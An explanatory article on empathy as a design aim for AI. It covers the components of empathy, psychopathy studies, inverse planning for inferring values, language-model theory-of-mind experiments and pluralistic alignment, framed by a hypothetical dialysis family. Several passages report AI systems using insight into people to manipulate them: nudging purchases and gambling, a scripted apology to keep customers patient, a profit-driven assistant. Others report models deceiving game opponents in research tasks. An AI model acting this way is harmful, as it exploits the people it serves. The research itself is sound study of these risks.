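# Empathy as a design target for AI systems: modelling and respecting the values of many human groups

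## What empathy is and why it is proposed as an aim for AI

Empathy is the capacity to understand what another being thinks, wants or feels and, on most definitions, to respond appropriately. Psychologists and philosophers have long studied it in people, and some researchers now propose it as a design target for artificial intelligence (AI). They want systems that understand what people in different families, religions and cultures value, and that give weight to those people's wellbeing. A system can understand people without caring about them, and much of the subject concerns this difference.

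In a hypothetical case, a 74-year-old woman with kidney failure has dialysis three days a week. She tells her family she wants to stop, which would end her life within a week or two. Her son shares her lifelong faith, which they both understand to forbid shortening a life. Her daughter left that faith years ago and thinks nobody owes God more suffering. They ask an AI assistant whether she should stop.

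### Three things that go by one name

To be useful, the assistant has to work out that the son hears "stop" as "kill", that the daughter sees his resistance as cruelty, and that the mother, when she says she is tired, may partly mean that she feels like a burden. Working out what another being believes, wants or feels is called cognitive empathy. Theory of mind is a narrower term for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Perspective-taking, also a narrower term, is reasoning about a situation from another person's position, with that person's knowledge and aims.

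The classic test of theory of mind is a short story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves the marble to a box, and Sally comes back. The person taking the test must say where Sally will look for the marble. To answer "in the basket", they have to track what Sally saw and therefore what she believes. Schaich Borg and Read (2024) point out in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* that they don't need to know anything about what she feels.

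Affective empathy is coming to share a feeling because someone else has it, as when a nurse's throat tightens because the daughter starts to cry. The nurse presumably also wants the family to get through this well. This is empathic concern, the motivation to make another's life go better, whether or not one shares the feeling. At the end of a double shift, she may feel little and still stay an extra hour to find a chaplain.

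Use of the term "empathy" varies widely. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* cites a review that counted 43 distinct definitions, and the psychologist Mark Davis says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees." Schaich Borg and Read use "motivated empathy" for what others call concern, compassion or sympathy.

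If the family's assistant belonged instead to a company that earns money from every dialysis session, it could have the same cognitive empathy and make the same inferences about the son's guilt, but use them to keep his mother on dialysis.

### Do they come apart in people?

Brain imaging gives one reason to treat the components as distinct. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, link cognitive empathy with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, affective empathy with the insula, and concern with regions involved in reward, according to *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (Radecki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026). But separate regions do not show that a person can lose one ability and keep another, so researchers also study people who seem to lack one. The standard example is psychopathy, a cluster of traits that includes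 callousness, manipulation and impulsiveness. People high in psychopathy are usually described as good at understanding what others think and feel but unconcerned about them.

Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010), in *Feeling, caring, knowing*, tested that account directly on 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Twenty-one had psychopathic tendencies, 21 had an autism spectrum diagnosis, 23 had conduct problems without callous traits, and 31 formed a comparison group. The boys answered questions about who believed what in a story about hidden chocolate, and described cartoons in which one triangle tricks another. They also read scenes in which they hurt another boy to get something or to retaliate, and rated from 1 to 4 how much they would care about the results, including the victim's feelings. Boys with psychopathic tendencies reported less empathy for victims than the comparison boys, but their perspective-taking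 did not differ significantly. Boys with autism showed the reverse pattern. Boys with only conduct problems did not differ from the comparison boys on either measure, so bad behaviour by itself does not explain the result.

The measures may not support such a neat finding. The chocolate story has right answers, but the caring measure relies on what the boys say about themselves, and a boy protecting his reputation may say he would not mind even if he would. With 21 boys per group, failing to find a difference in perspective-taking is also only weak evidence that none exists.

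Radecki and colleagues studied 804 men in United States prisons. The men rated their own perspective-taking and concern on a questionnaire, and trained staff scored their psychopathy from 0 to 40 using interviews and prison files. The 178 men who scored 30 or more reported less perspective-taking and concern than the 289 who scored 20 or less, and the gap in concern was larger. The gap in perspective-taking was no longer significant once the researchers held concern constant, but the gap in concern remained significant when they held perspective-taking constant. Part of this link comes from how psychopathy was measured, because callousness and lack of empathy count toward the score.

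Other evidence fits the usual account less well. The meta-analysis *No feelings for me, no feelings for you* found that psychopathy correlates at −0.29 with concern and at −0.22 with perspective-taking. These correlations correspond to about 8 and 5 per cent of the variation between people, which is too small and too similar to suggest that one ability is destroyed and the other untouched. Results also depend on who answers the questions. According to *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, young people's own answers show little or no shortfall in cognitive empathy, while their parents and teachers report the largest shortfalls.

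The most radical challenge is the claim that psychopathic people have little or no empathy deficit. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and three co-authors reviewed 66 studies of people assessed with the psychopathy checklists, a review summarised in Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* Of 1,672 reported effects, 89 per cent were null. Small studies routinely miss real but modest effects, but if that explained the nulls, they would be less common in the studies with more statistical power. They were more common (89 per cent against 81). The reviewers could not pool the effect sizes, because more than a third of the studies reported their statistics incompletely. The review is therefore evidence against a large, general deficit, but it does not rule out a modest one in concern.

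Distinguishing ability from habit reconciles part of this, since a man may be fully able to see his victim's side but seldom try to. *Rational, emotional, or both?* brings together studies in which people high in psychopathic traits do about as well as anyone when a task explicitly demands that they take another's perspective, and considerably worse when it does not. The questionnaire in the prison study measures habit, the "tendency to spontaneously adopt the psychological point of view of others".

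The argument about machines requires only that the ability to understand others does not by itself produce concern for them. The human evidence supports this modest claim, and an engineer can build a program that labels the emotions on a face but has no motives.

### Preference, value and welfare

Suppose the assistant does have concern for the mother. It still has to know what to want for her.

The patient's preference is how she ranks her options, as shown by what she chooses or says. She has said she wants to stop treatment, so an assistant following her preference should help the family arrange a good death at home. Her values are the lasting standards by which she judges options. For fifty years, one of them has been that her life is not hers to shorten, and by that standard she should keep to the full treatment schedule. Her welfare is how well her life goes for her, which can differ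 from what she chooses or approves. Her doctors think that two gentler sessions a week, with treatment for her pain and for a depression nobody has looked into, would give her some months she would be glad of. If they are right, an assistant concerned with her welfare should support changing the treatment before anyone decides whether to end it.

Some philosophers would say that welfare is a matter of preference, because a life goes well exactly to the extent that it gives a person what she wants. But they usually mean what she would want if she were well informed and thinking clearly, which may differ from what she said she wanted after a bad session. Her son would object that keeping faith with God is what is good for her, however much discomfort it brings. An assistant that aims to "do what is best for the patient" has already taken a position in this dispute.

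### The argument for empathy as a target

The case for building empathy into AI starts from the limits of rules. Suppose a patient wants to stop treatment on a machine that keeps her alive, and her doctors recommend a reduced schedule instead. An assistant that follows the patient's stated wishes would help her stop. One that never advises a step leading to death would try to keep her on the machine, and one that defers to the doctors would recommend the reduced schedule. A further rule could rank these three, but the ranking would eventually be plainly wrong for some other family.

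According to this argument, an agent that understands people can do better in such gaps because it can see what a rule was for. It might notice that nobody has asked the mother whether she feels like a burden, and that her answer could change what all three of them want.

But an AI system can use its understanding of people to harm them as well as help them. Schaich Borg and Read describe how a system that understands people well could nudge them to buy harmful products, gamble money they cannot spare or give up private information. They also quote an apology that researchers scripted for a customer-service AI, "Sorry, I know you must think I am stupid", meant to keep customers patient with its mistakes. They conclude that a system that understands people should also have concern for them.

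That conclusion draws the most dispute. Few people doubt that a company or a fraudster could misuse a machine's insight, but they disagree about whether the remedy has to be built into the machine. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue in *Science Robotics* that it does. They say that current work on artificial empathy concentrates on cognition and performance, overlooks affect, and so promotes sociopathic behaviour, and that only a "fully empathic" AI, with some vulnerability of its own, will protect human welfare. Their argument relies on a loose comparison with human psychopathy. A callous person serves his own appetites, whereas the dialysis company's assistant does harm because the company wants to sell sessions. A law or an honest label might prevent that harm without giving the machine any concern for people. A defender can reply that laws and labels are also rules,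 and that the argument for empathy began with the problem that rules don't cover every case. Neither side has evidence that settles the dispute.

Supporters add that a machine might avoid some human failings in empathy. *In praise of empathic AI* (2024) notes that ChatGPT, unlike people, does not tend to withhold empathy from strangers or tire of expressing it.

Much of the practical work concerns language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of writing how likely each possible next fragment of text is, given the text so far. It writes an answer by repeatedly picking a fragment and adding it to the text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on selected examples to change how it behaves. For instance, a developer might fine-tune the family's assistant on conversations that experienced hospital chaplains handled well. A reward function is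 a rule that scores an agent's behaviour or situation during learning, and training pushes the agent towards whatever scores higher. If the rule scores the assistant by how warmly families rate it, training will favour answers that earn warm ratings, whether or not they help.

### Which empathy, and for whom?

In a paper presented at the 2024 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), Schaich Borg and Read split empathy into 17 requirements, such as knowing what a person perceives, feeling something oneself, or having the right motive. They ask which of these an AI system must meet for a given use, without picking one definition of empathy as the true one, and work through three medical uses.

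A system that answers medical questions online only has to respond suitably, show that it understands the person's situation and leave that person willing to ask again. Accurate knowledge of the person's beliefs and feelings helps, but is not strictly necessary. An assistant for elderly or disabled people needs more, including knowledge of what they perceive. To guide a disoriented man home, for instance, it has to know whether he has noticed the traffic and can hear its instructions. Neither system needs feelings, though imitating them may help. Users responded well when ChatGPT said it was sorry to someone who had got bleach in their eye.

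If patients of an AI care provider, such as a therapist, benefit because they feel that someone truly cares, then by Schaich Borg and Read's criteria the system needs real feelings about the patient's welfare, and those feelings must drive its actions. They say nobody knows how to build such a system, or whether anyone ever will.

The scheme is useful for judging products. Many systems sold as empathic read emotions from faces but cannot represent what a person has seen or believes, which the Sally story requires. Schaich Borg and Read suggest labels, similar to nutrition labels, that tell users which capabilities a product has. However, they arrived at the requirements by reasoning, and they acknowledge that researchers have little evidence about which ones matter in which settings. Each of their medical examples also has only one person receiving empathy, whereas the family has three. A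 sentence such as "you have all done enough" might comfort the daughter and appal the son.

*Is Empathic AI Possible?*, a chapter by Mohammad Atari, Firat Seker and Aliah Zewail in *Empathy and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), addresses that difficulty. They argue against the assumption that empathy has one universal definition that developers could build towards. Empathy, they say, takes several forms and depends on context, and people belong to many groups at once. They want developers to ask "What kind of empathy?" and "Empathy for whom?" instead of whether empathic AI is possible. They also point to cultural bias in the models. A separate paper by Zewail, Atari and two co-authors found that language models "stereotype the moral values of non-Western populations in predictable ways", according to UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*.

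Even if all this is true, concern may be the same everywhere, a wish that another's life go well, with only its expression varying. An assistant would then need to learn when to be blunt and when to mention God, and that may be enough for much everyday advice. But the son and daughter disagree about what a good life for their mother would be, so adjusting its tone would not help the assistant decide whether to help her stop.

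## How a machine infers what one person believes and wants

An assistant for a divided family can observe only what each person says and does, and has to infer from that what they believe and want. The best-developed method for this is inverse planning, which works backwards from a person's actions to the beliefs and wants that probably led to them. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe proposed it in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* as a model of how people understand one another. It relies on a principle of rationality, roughly that people choose actions they believe will serve their goals.

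### Working back from a choice

The machine begins with a list of candidate mental states, such as "likes vegetarian food" and "has no preference". For each candidate, it calculates how likely the person would be to act as she did if that candidate were true. It then applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies this likelihood by how plausible the candidate was beforehand. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) writes the rule as follows, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

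P(mental state | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | mental state, environment) × P(mental state | environment)

People do not always take their best option, so many models assume only that they take better options more often. In these models, the probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to exp(β × utility), where utility is how good the option is for her and β is how consistently she picks better options. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high β she almost always takes the best option.

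Suppose a guest at a street festival passes a nearby meat stall and goes to a vegetarian stall further on. The extra walk costs her 1 unit of utility. On one hypothesis, vegetarian food is worth an extra 2 to her, and on the other it is worth nothing extra. With β = 1, the numbers are:

| Hypothesis | Utility of meat stall | Utility of vegetarian stall | Probability that she walks on |
|---|---|---|---|
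| Vegetarian food is worth 2 extra | 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 | e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.73 |
| No preference | 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.27 |

If the machine starts with even odds, the probability that she values vegetarian food is 0.5 × 0.73 / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27), or about 0.73. If she does the same the next day, the probability rises to about 0.88.

Both of the machine's starting assumptions affect the result. If it assumed that she chose much more consistently (β = 3), a single choice would be enough to raise the probability that she values vegetarian food to 0.95. If it instead used β = 1 and initially assumed that only one guest in ten values vegetarian food, a single choice would give a probability of 0.23.

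In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) used the same method to build a model that infers what someone believes, wants and perceives together. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) describes a task from this line of work. A student can see a Korean food truck, but a wall hides a second parking spot. The student walks round the wall, finds a Lebanese truck, turns back and eats Korean food. The best explanation is that the student wanted Mexican food and hoped to find it behind the wall, even though no Mexican truck is there. On this task, the model's inferences closely matched people's. According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, similar models also come close to people's judgements about others' costs, habits and intelligence.

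Someone still has to decide which mental states the model should include. The food-truck model needs a belief about what is behind the wall, but the festival model does not. *AutoToM* (2025) automates this decision. It proposes a set of mental variables for the question, runs the inference and adjusts the set as needed.

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to long sequences of actions, such as a driver's routes over a month, and infers a reward function that would explain the whole sequence. Engineers often prefer this to copying the behaviour, because a reward function carries over to new situations. For example, a machine that had learned what the guest values could pick a dish for her in a restaurant, where having only copied her walk would be useless. Assistance games, in which a machine acts for a person whose reward function it has to learn, build on this inference.

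### The same choice can come from different values

The guest may like the taste of vegetables, she may be looking after her heart, or her religion may forbid meat. If each of these makes vegetarian food worth an extra 2, they all predict her choice equally well, so Bayes' rule cannot separate them. Suppose the machine gives these three explanations and "no preference" a probability of 25 per cent each. After two walks to the vegetarian stall, "no preference" has fallen to about 4 per cent and the other three have risen to 32 per cent each. None of them will pass a third, however often she goes back. A host who has run out of vegetarian food needs to know her reason. He can apologise and offer her chicken if she chose vegetables for their taste, but the same offer may insult her if her religion forbids meat.

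Observing her in other situations can help. If she happily orders deep-fried cheese, health becomes a less likely explanation. If she refuses a chicken dish that she says smells wonderful, taste becomes less likely. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept that observing a perfectly rational person in enough different situations can resolve this kind of ambiguity. But they show that people who make mistakes present a worse problem, which more observation does not necessarily solve.

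One argument divides a person into a reward function, which holds what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions. The planner contains all her good sense and all her biases. A machine observes only her behaviour and has to infer both parts. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. This is simple to prove, because one such planner produces the behaviour whatever the person wants.

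Three odd readings therefore fit everything the guest does. She may want nothing and walk to the vegetarian stall automatically. She may be perfectly rational and want, at every moment, exactly what she is doing. Or she may hate whatever she does and always pick the worst option. More data cannot rule these out, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the machine can already predict her behaviour perfectly.

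The usual scientific preference for the simplest explanation does not rule out the odd readings. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and the odd readings are among the shortest. Each takes only a few lines more than a description of the behaviour itself. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also adds almost nothing, so "she loves vegetables and chooses well" is about as simple as "she hates vegetables and chooses badly". They conjecture, with informal arguments, that a realistic account of her would be long, because it would have to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. The whole result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the realistic account is the shortest.

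Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, which it cannot learn from observation alone. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. However, Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A machine may therefore infer a person's values using assumptions from a culture other than her own.

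An engineer can easily rule out the possibility that a guest hates everything she does, but more ordinary cases are difficult. If a mother with kidney failure misses a dialysis session, she may have a settled wish to stop treatment, or she may be too depressed to get out of bed. Asking her helps, but her answer is also behaviour that needs interpretation, because people's reports of their own values can shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

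### Learning how someone weighs their values

One way to supply some of the missing information is to tell the machine in advance which values matter and have experts show it what each one requires. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does this. They define a value system as a person's ranking of options according to several values, some of which count more than others. Surveys can also estimate value systems, but they require a lot of human work.

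One example is a driver with two possible routes. The short one runs through a congested city centre and scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability. The motorway takes a little longer but burns much less fuel, and scores −2.1 and −1.2. The driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability, so her weighted score is 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 for the city route and 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4 for the motorway, and she takes the motorway. Any driver who gives efficiency less than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability would make the same choice, so an observer can infer only an upper limit on that ratio from one trip. An observer who assumed that people simply follow their most important value would wrongly conclude that she puts sustainability first.

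The machine learns what each value requires before it infers anything about an individual. Experts compare pairs of routes on one value at a time and state how much better one is than the other, as a number between 0 and 1. One neural network learns from these comparisons to score each stretch of road for efficiency, and another learns to score it for sustainability. The size of the difference matters because the scores are later added together. Knowing only that a driver always picks route A over B and C would also not show how B compares with C.

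The machine then observes a particular driver's routes and uses inverse reinforcement learning to find her weights. It starts with a guess, predicts how often a driver with those weights would use each road, and adjusts the weights until the predictions resemble her actual road use. The weights are easy to read, so she could in principle inspect them and object. This is an advantage over methods that imitate her without showing which values guide her choices.

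The method assumes that everyone means roughly the same thing by each value, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues admit is often untrue. Fairness, for example, can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. The son and daughter in the dialysis case might both say that they value their mother's dignity and mean opposite things by it. The method also adds values up in a weighted sum, so enough of one can always make up for a loss in another. A son who believes that nobody may shorten a life would not trade that rule for any amount of another value, so a weighted sum would misrepresent him even if it predicted most of what he does.

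So far, the evidence comes from two simulations. In one, a firefighter weighs professional practice against saving as many people as possible. In the other, drivers weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency on a network of 714 road segments based on part of Shanghai. The simulated people choose by weighted sums, as the method assumes, so these tests cannot show whether real people choose this way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave that question to future work.

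### Theory or simulation

All of these methods give the machine a theory of how wants lead to actions. Psychologists have long debated whether people understand each other in this way. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) sets out three main positions. Modular theories hold that part of the brain is specialised for understanding other minds. According to theory-theory, people form, test and revise something like scientific theories about minds. According to simulation theory, they use their own minds as a model and ask what they would do with the other person's beliefs and desires. A machine could likewise reason from an explicit model of the guest, or it could feed her situation into its own decision-making and see what it would do.

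Inference based on a theory of behaviour typically goes wrong by treating a person's regular failings as things they want. Models that use the exp(β × utility) rule treat mistakes as random noise, which should average out over time. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work showing that people's mistakes are often systematic and that repeated mistakes distort the inference. If depression keeps the mother in bed every Monday, the machine counts each missed session as further evidence that she does not want dialysis, and assigns an ever higher probability to that false conclusion.

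Simulation typically goes wrong when the simulator projects its own knowledge and values onto someone else. For example, a host who eats vegetables for his health will assume that his guest eats them for the same reason. The method works only to the extent that the two minds are alike, so a machine that has never been hungry or prayed may be poor at simulating someone who has.

Cuzzolin objects that storing a separate theory for every kind of person would be wasteful. He proposes that a machine with no evidence about someone should start by simulating them with its own reasoning, then keep updating its model with experience. This seems sensible for predicting where a stranger will look for her keys, but it is riskier for values, because the machine's first guess may offend someone before it has any evidence about them.

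### What language models can do

A language model is trained on many stories about people with mistaken beliefs, but it has no built-in procedure for inverse planning. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) reviews the early tests, most of which used stories like the one about Sally's marble. In one test, GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks. Other researchers found that small, irrelevant changes to such stories made models fail, which suggested that the models were matching familiar patterns.

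Ackerman therefore built a text game in which models have to act on what others know. The model and one teammate play against a team of opponents. The model reads who enters and leaves a room and who moves which object, and then learns which player will have to name the contents of a container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the answer, the model can tell another player something or ask a question, which loses it half a point, or it can pass and lose nothing. If someone swapped an apple for a ball, the model should tell its teammate if the teammate had left the room before the swap, but pass if the teammate saw it.

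Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 ten times on each of 26 scenarios, and ten people once on the same scenarios. When models had to act without writing out any reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the most recent ones matched or exceeded the human players at tracking what others knew. Extra changes in what a player knew made the successful models less accurate, but extra irrelevant events did not, which suggests that these models were keeping track of knowledge. Even older models did well when they could reason in writing.

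Models were much worse at recognising their own ignorance. When a model's own character had left the room, the model should have asked what had changed. No model did this notably better than chance without written reasoning, though several recent models reached human level with it. The human players came from online groups interested in AI alignment, and Ackerman uses their results only to confirm that people can play the game.

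*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) supports the finding that newer models do well. It compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of models from four families in economic games. In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk, while an employer, played by a program that adapts to the employee's expectations, decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent reasoned at one of three depths, and GPT-5 adjusted to it better than people did.

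Weaker models earned less in the inspection game, but did better when prompted to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though Gemini's predictions were right less than half the time. A higher payoff in a social game therefore doesn't prove that a model understands the other player better.

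### How a model passes the Sally test

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied what happens inside a model when it answers such a question correctly. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which processes text through 48 layers in sequence. Each layer has 40 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones.

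The researchers wrote pairs of stories that differed in one respect. In one story, Alice sees a food truck move to another street. In the other, she drives away before it moves. The researchers copied one attention head's output from one story into the other and measured how much the model's answer changed. They repeated this for every head and found two largely separate groups. The first group, mainly in layers 29 to 35, signals whether Alice's belief is out of date. The second, mainly in layers 36 to 46, then retrieves the old street or the new one.

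Many of the same heads also matter for questions that have nothing to do with a mind. Sahin and colleagues asked the model about a photograph taken before the truck moved, and about Python programs in which a list is either an independent copy of another list or a second name for it. The pattern of which heads mattered for out-of-date beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and at 0.90 with the pattern for code. The researchers then extracted the "out of date" signal from each kind of task and added it to the relevant heads while the model answered questions about Alice. The signal from photographs shifted the scores of the two possible answers by 23.2 points, slightly more than the signal from belief stories (20.9), and the signal from code shifted them by 15.6. The signals transferred less well to the photograph and code questions. On photograph questions, for instance,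 the code signal had 23 per cent of the photograph signal's effect.

These models can apparently pass the test with a general mechanism that detects when a copy no longer matches the original. That could be enough for an assistant to detect that the son has not heard about the gentler dialysis schedule, but it would not explain why the news might matter to him. The experiments used three simple story templates and two models, the second being Gemma-2-27B-it, and did not cover desires or intentions. Sahin and colleagues do not rule out that other parts of the models deal specifically with beliefs.

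### Recognising a belief without using it

Ackerman found that models could often describe a belief that they failed to act on. In one follow-up, several models answering without written reasoning correctly stated what a teammate falsely believed 99.7 per cent of the time. In a similar follow-up, models playing the game itself chose the right action in only 64.3 per cent of the scenarios that depended on whether the teammate's belief was true or false. When Ackerman replaced the story with a plain list of who knew what, they chose correctly 97.4 per cent of the time.

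In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) studied the gap between recognising a mental state (explicit theory of mind) and using it to predict or judge behaviour (applied theory of mind). They tested three fairly small models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on four existing sets of questions. In one set, SimpleToM, each two-sentence story describes someone who lacks some information, such as a shopper who cannot see that a product is defective. The model has to say whether the person knows this information, what the person will do, and whether that behaviour is reasonable.

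Llama-3.1-8B identified the mental state correctly 99.4 per cent of the time but predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9 per cent. Each question offers two answers, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. The model must usually have predicted that the shopper would act as if she knew about the defect. Simulation typically produces this error, but the result does not show that the model was simulating anyone.

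Saxena and colleagues then tried to close the gap. Reminding Llama of the character's mental state raised the accuracy of its predictions from 28.9 to 63.2 per cent. Brief extra training on a related question and its answer raised accuracy to only 37.1 per cent alone, but to 69.7 per cent when combined with the reminder. Showing Llama the answered question without training raised accuracy to 66.0 per cent, but lowered the accuracy of its judgements of whether behaviour was reasonable from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent.

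Much of Llama's failure on this test therefore came from not using information it could already identify. This explanation does not fit every task, since the gap was small or absent on a set of stories with several characters. On DynToM, a set about how mental states change over time, the models did poorly even when given a table of those states, and the best scored 42.2 per cent. All the questions were multiple choice, and Saxena and colleagues leave open whether larger models have the same gap.

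*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested whether models can influence another agent's beliefs through actions as well as words. Two simulated characters share a room with two boxes, one of which contains money. One character knows which one and must either help or mislead the other. Over ten rounds they can move, turn and change their facial expressions, and they speak in rounds three, six and nine. The researchers ran 200 trials with each of 13 models, 11 of which process images as well as text. Half the trials were cooperative and half competitive. In half of each kind, the instructions told the informed character to take the other's beliefs into account.

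That instruction did not reliably change the behaviour of the image-and-text models. Most could not give consistent signals with their movement and gaze. One of the larger models, InternVL with 14 billion parameters, signalled clearly, but the character receiving its signals did not reliably follow them. Only PCM-LLM, a system with a hand-built component that represents the other character's beliefs, succeeded throughout. When its informed character competed without trying to deceive, the other character followed its signals closely, scoring 0.90 on a scale from −1 to 1. When it tried to deceive, the score fell to −0.44, meaning that the other character tended to choose against its signals. Yan and colleagues consider this consistent with successful deception.

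These failures may be due as much to trouble controlling a character's movements as to trouble understanding what another mind believes or wants. Some models hardly moved their characters, and one gave clearer signals when the researchers removed its visual input. Yan and colleagues did not test people. They also tested no image-and-text model above 15 billion parameters, so their results provide little evidence about the strongest systems.

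Failing to use an inference is a different fault from not caring about the person. Saxena and colleagues describe an assistant that recognises that a user is unaware of a risk but does not predict that the user will therefore take it, and so gives no warning. Another assistant might predict this correctly and stay silent because nothing in its training favours a warning. The user comes to the same harm in both cases, but reminding the assistant of what the user does not know would help only in the first.

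Ackerman's game shows that a model that makes better use of what it infers about others can also be better at deceiving them. The rules allow lying, and models that reasoned in writing were much better at giving up half a point to mislead an opponent who knew the truth, and at keeping it when the opponent was already wrong. The newest versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors, and Ackerman suggests character training may be the reason. However, a model could learn to lie less without caring about the opponent.

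## How a system represents the values of many groups

A system that serves a whole city or religion has to represent people who disagree. Standard training methods fit a language model to the average preference of the people who rate its replies, and an average can hide disagreement completely. Suppose half of the mourners who write to a chatbot want a reply that affirms their faith, the other half want a secular one, and each mourner picks their preferred kind nine times in ten. Across all mourners, each kind of reply wins half the time, as it would if no one had a preference. Pluralistic alignment means training or designing AI to reflect differences in human values instead of one averaged standard.

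### Three targets

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three things it could mean for a system to represent the values of many groups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to October 2026, illustrate all three with the question of whether an invented city should expand its car-free streets. In this city, 50 per cent of people want to expand them broadly, 30 per cent want to expand them with exemptions, and 20 per cent want to keep current access.

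Overton pluralism means covering the range of defensible views. A model with this aim would set out all three positions, including the one that only a fifth of people hold. The name comes from the "Overton window", political science's term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Someone has to decide where the window ends, and a window that is too wide presents fringe claims as equal to serious ones. Wu and Bodhwani therefore want two measures reported together. Coverage is the share of human-supported positions that the model mentions. Validity is the share of the model's listed positions that have human support. A reply that lists the city's three positions and two more that nobody holds has a coverage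 of 1 but a validity of 0.6.

Steerable pluralism means that a model faithfully follows a stated perspective. If a user tells the model to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, its whole answer should follow from that priority. Developers have to decide which perspectives to allow, since few would want a model that argues faithfully for hatred of a minority. A perspective as broad as "a religious person" also risks producing stereotypes.

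Distributional pluralism means matching how common each answer is. Over many runs, the model should favour broad expansion about half the time, exemptions 30 per cent of the time and current access 20 per cent of the time. This is useful for trying out a survey before paying for it, but it suits advice badly, because someone who asks once would receive one of the three answers by lottery. The model would also repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it. Wu and Bodhwani write this target as:

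P_model(y | x, g) ≈ P_human(y | x, g)

Here x is the question, y is one possible answer, and g is the group whose answers the model should match. P_human is the share of people in g who give answer y to question x, and P_model is the probability that the model gives it. The sign ≈ means the two should be close for every answer. Researchers know the target, P_human, only as an estimate from a sample of people.

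For the family divided over dialysis, an Overton answer seems the most useful of the three. It would lay out the reasonable views on stopping treatment, including some that neither the son nor the daughter has considered. A steerable assistant could argue from the son's faith when he asks and from the daughter's convictions when she does, which might make each of them more certain without bringing them closer together.

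### Whose answers count

Each of these targets requires a human reference, the population whose answers define success. A view can be mainstream in one country and fringe in another, so which views count as defensible in an Overton answer depends on the population chosen. A developer who claims that a model accurately represents the views of people with limited mobility needs evidence of what those people think.

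Wu and Bodhwani use an invented example to show how a poor choice of reference can hide complete failure. Two groups of equal size choose between options A and B, and the model swaps the groups' preferences. The last column gives the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the human and model shares.

| | Share of people who choose A | Model's probability of A | Distance |
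|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Second group | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Both groups together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The errors cancel, so the model matches the national average exactly but is off by 0.6 for each group. A developer who checked only the average would report a perfect score.

Checking smaller groups helps until the samples become too small. A national survey of thousands of people may include only a handful of older women from one religious minority, so an estimate of their views may be mostly noise. A small distance between predicted and actual answers can also mislead. If members of a group split 70, 20 and 10 per cent over three answers and a model predicts 70, 30 and 0, the distance is only 0.1, yet the model omits the view of one person in ten.

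### What the system learns from

The easiest information to collect about a group is a demographic label, such as a country, an age band or a religion. Labels show whom a developer claims to represent, but they leave out why anyone holds a view and how much members of the group differ. The son and daughter in the dialysis case grew up in one household and would share most labels. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested how much labels help a model predict the ratings that individuals give. They generally helped little, except in a survey of American political opinion, where party affiliation was highly informative.

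Survey answers are better evidence because they record what share of the people sampled chose each option. However, respondents can choose only from the options given, usually without giving reasons, and the wording of a question can shift their answers.

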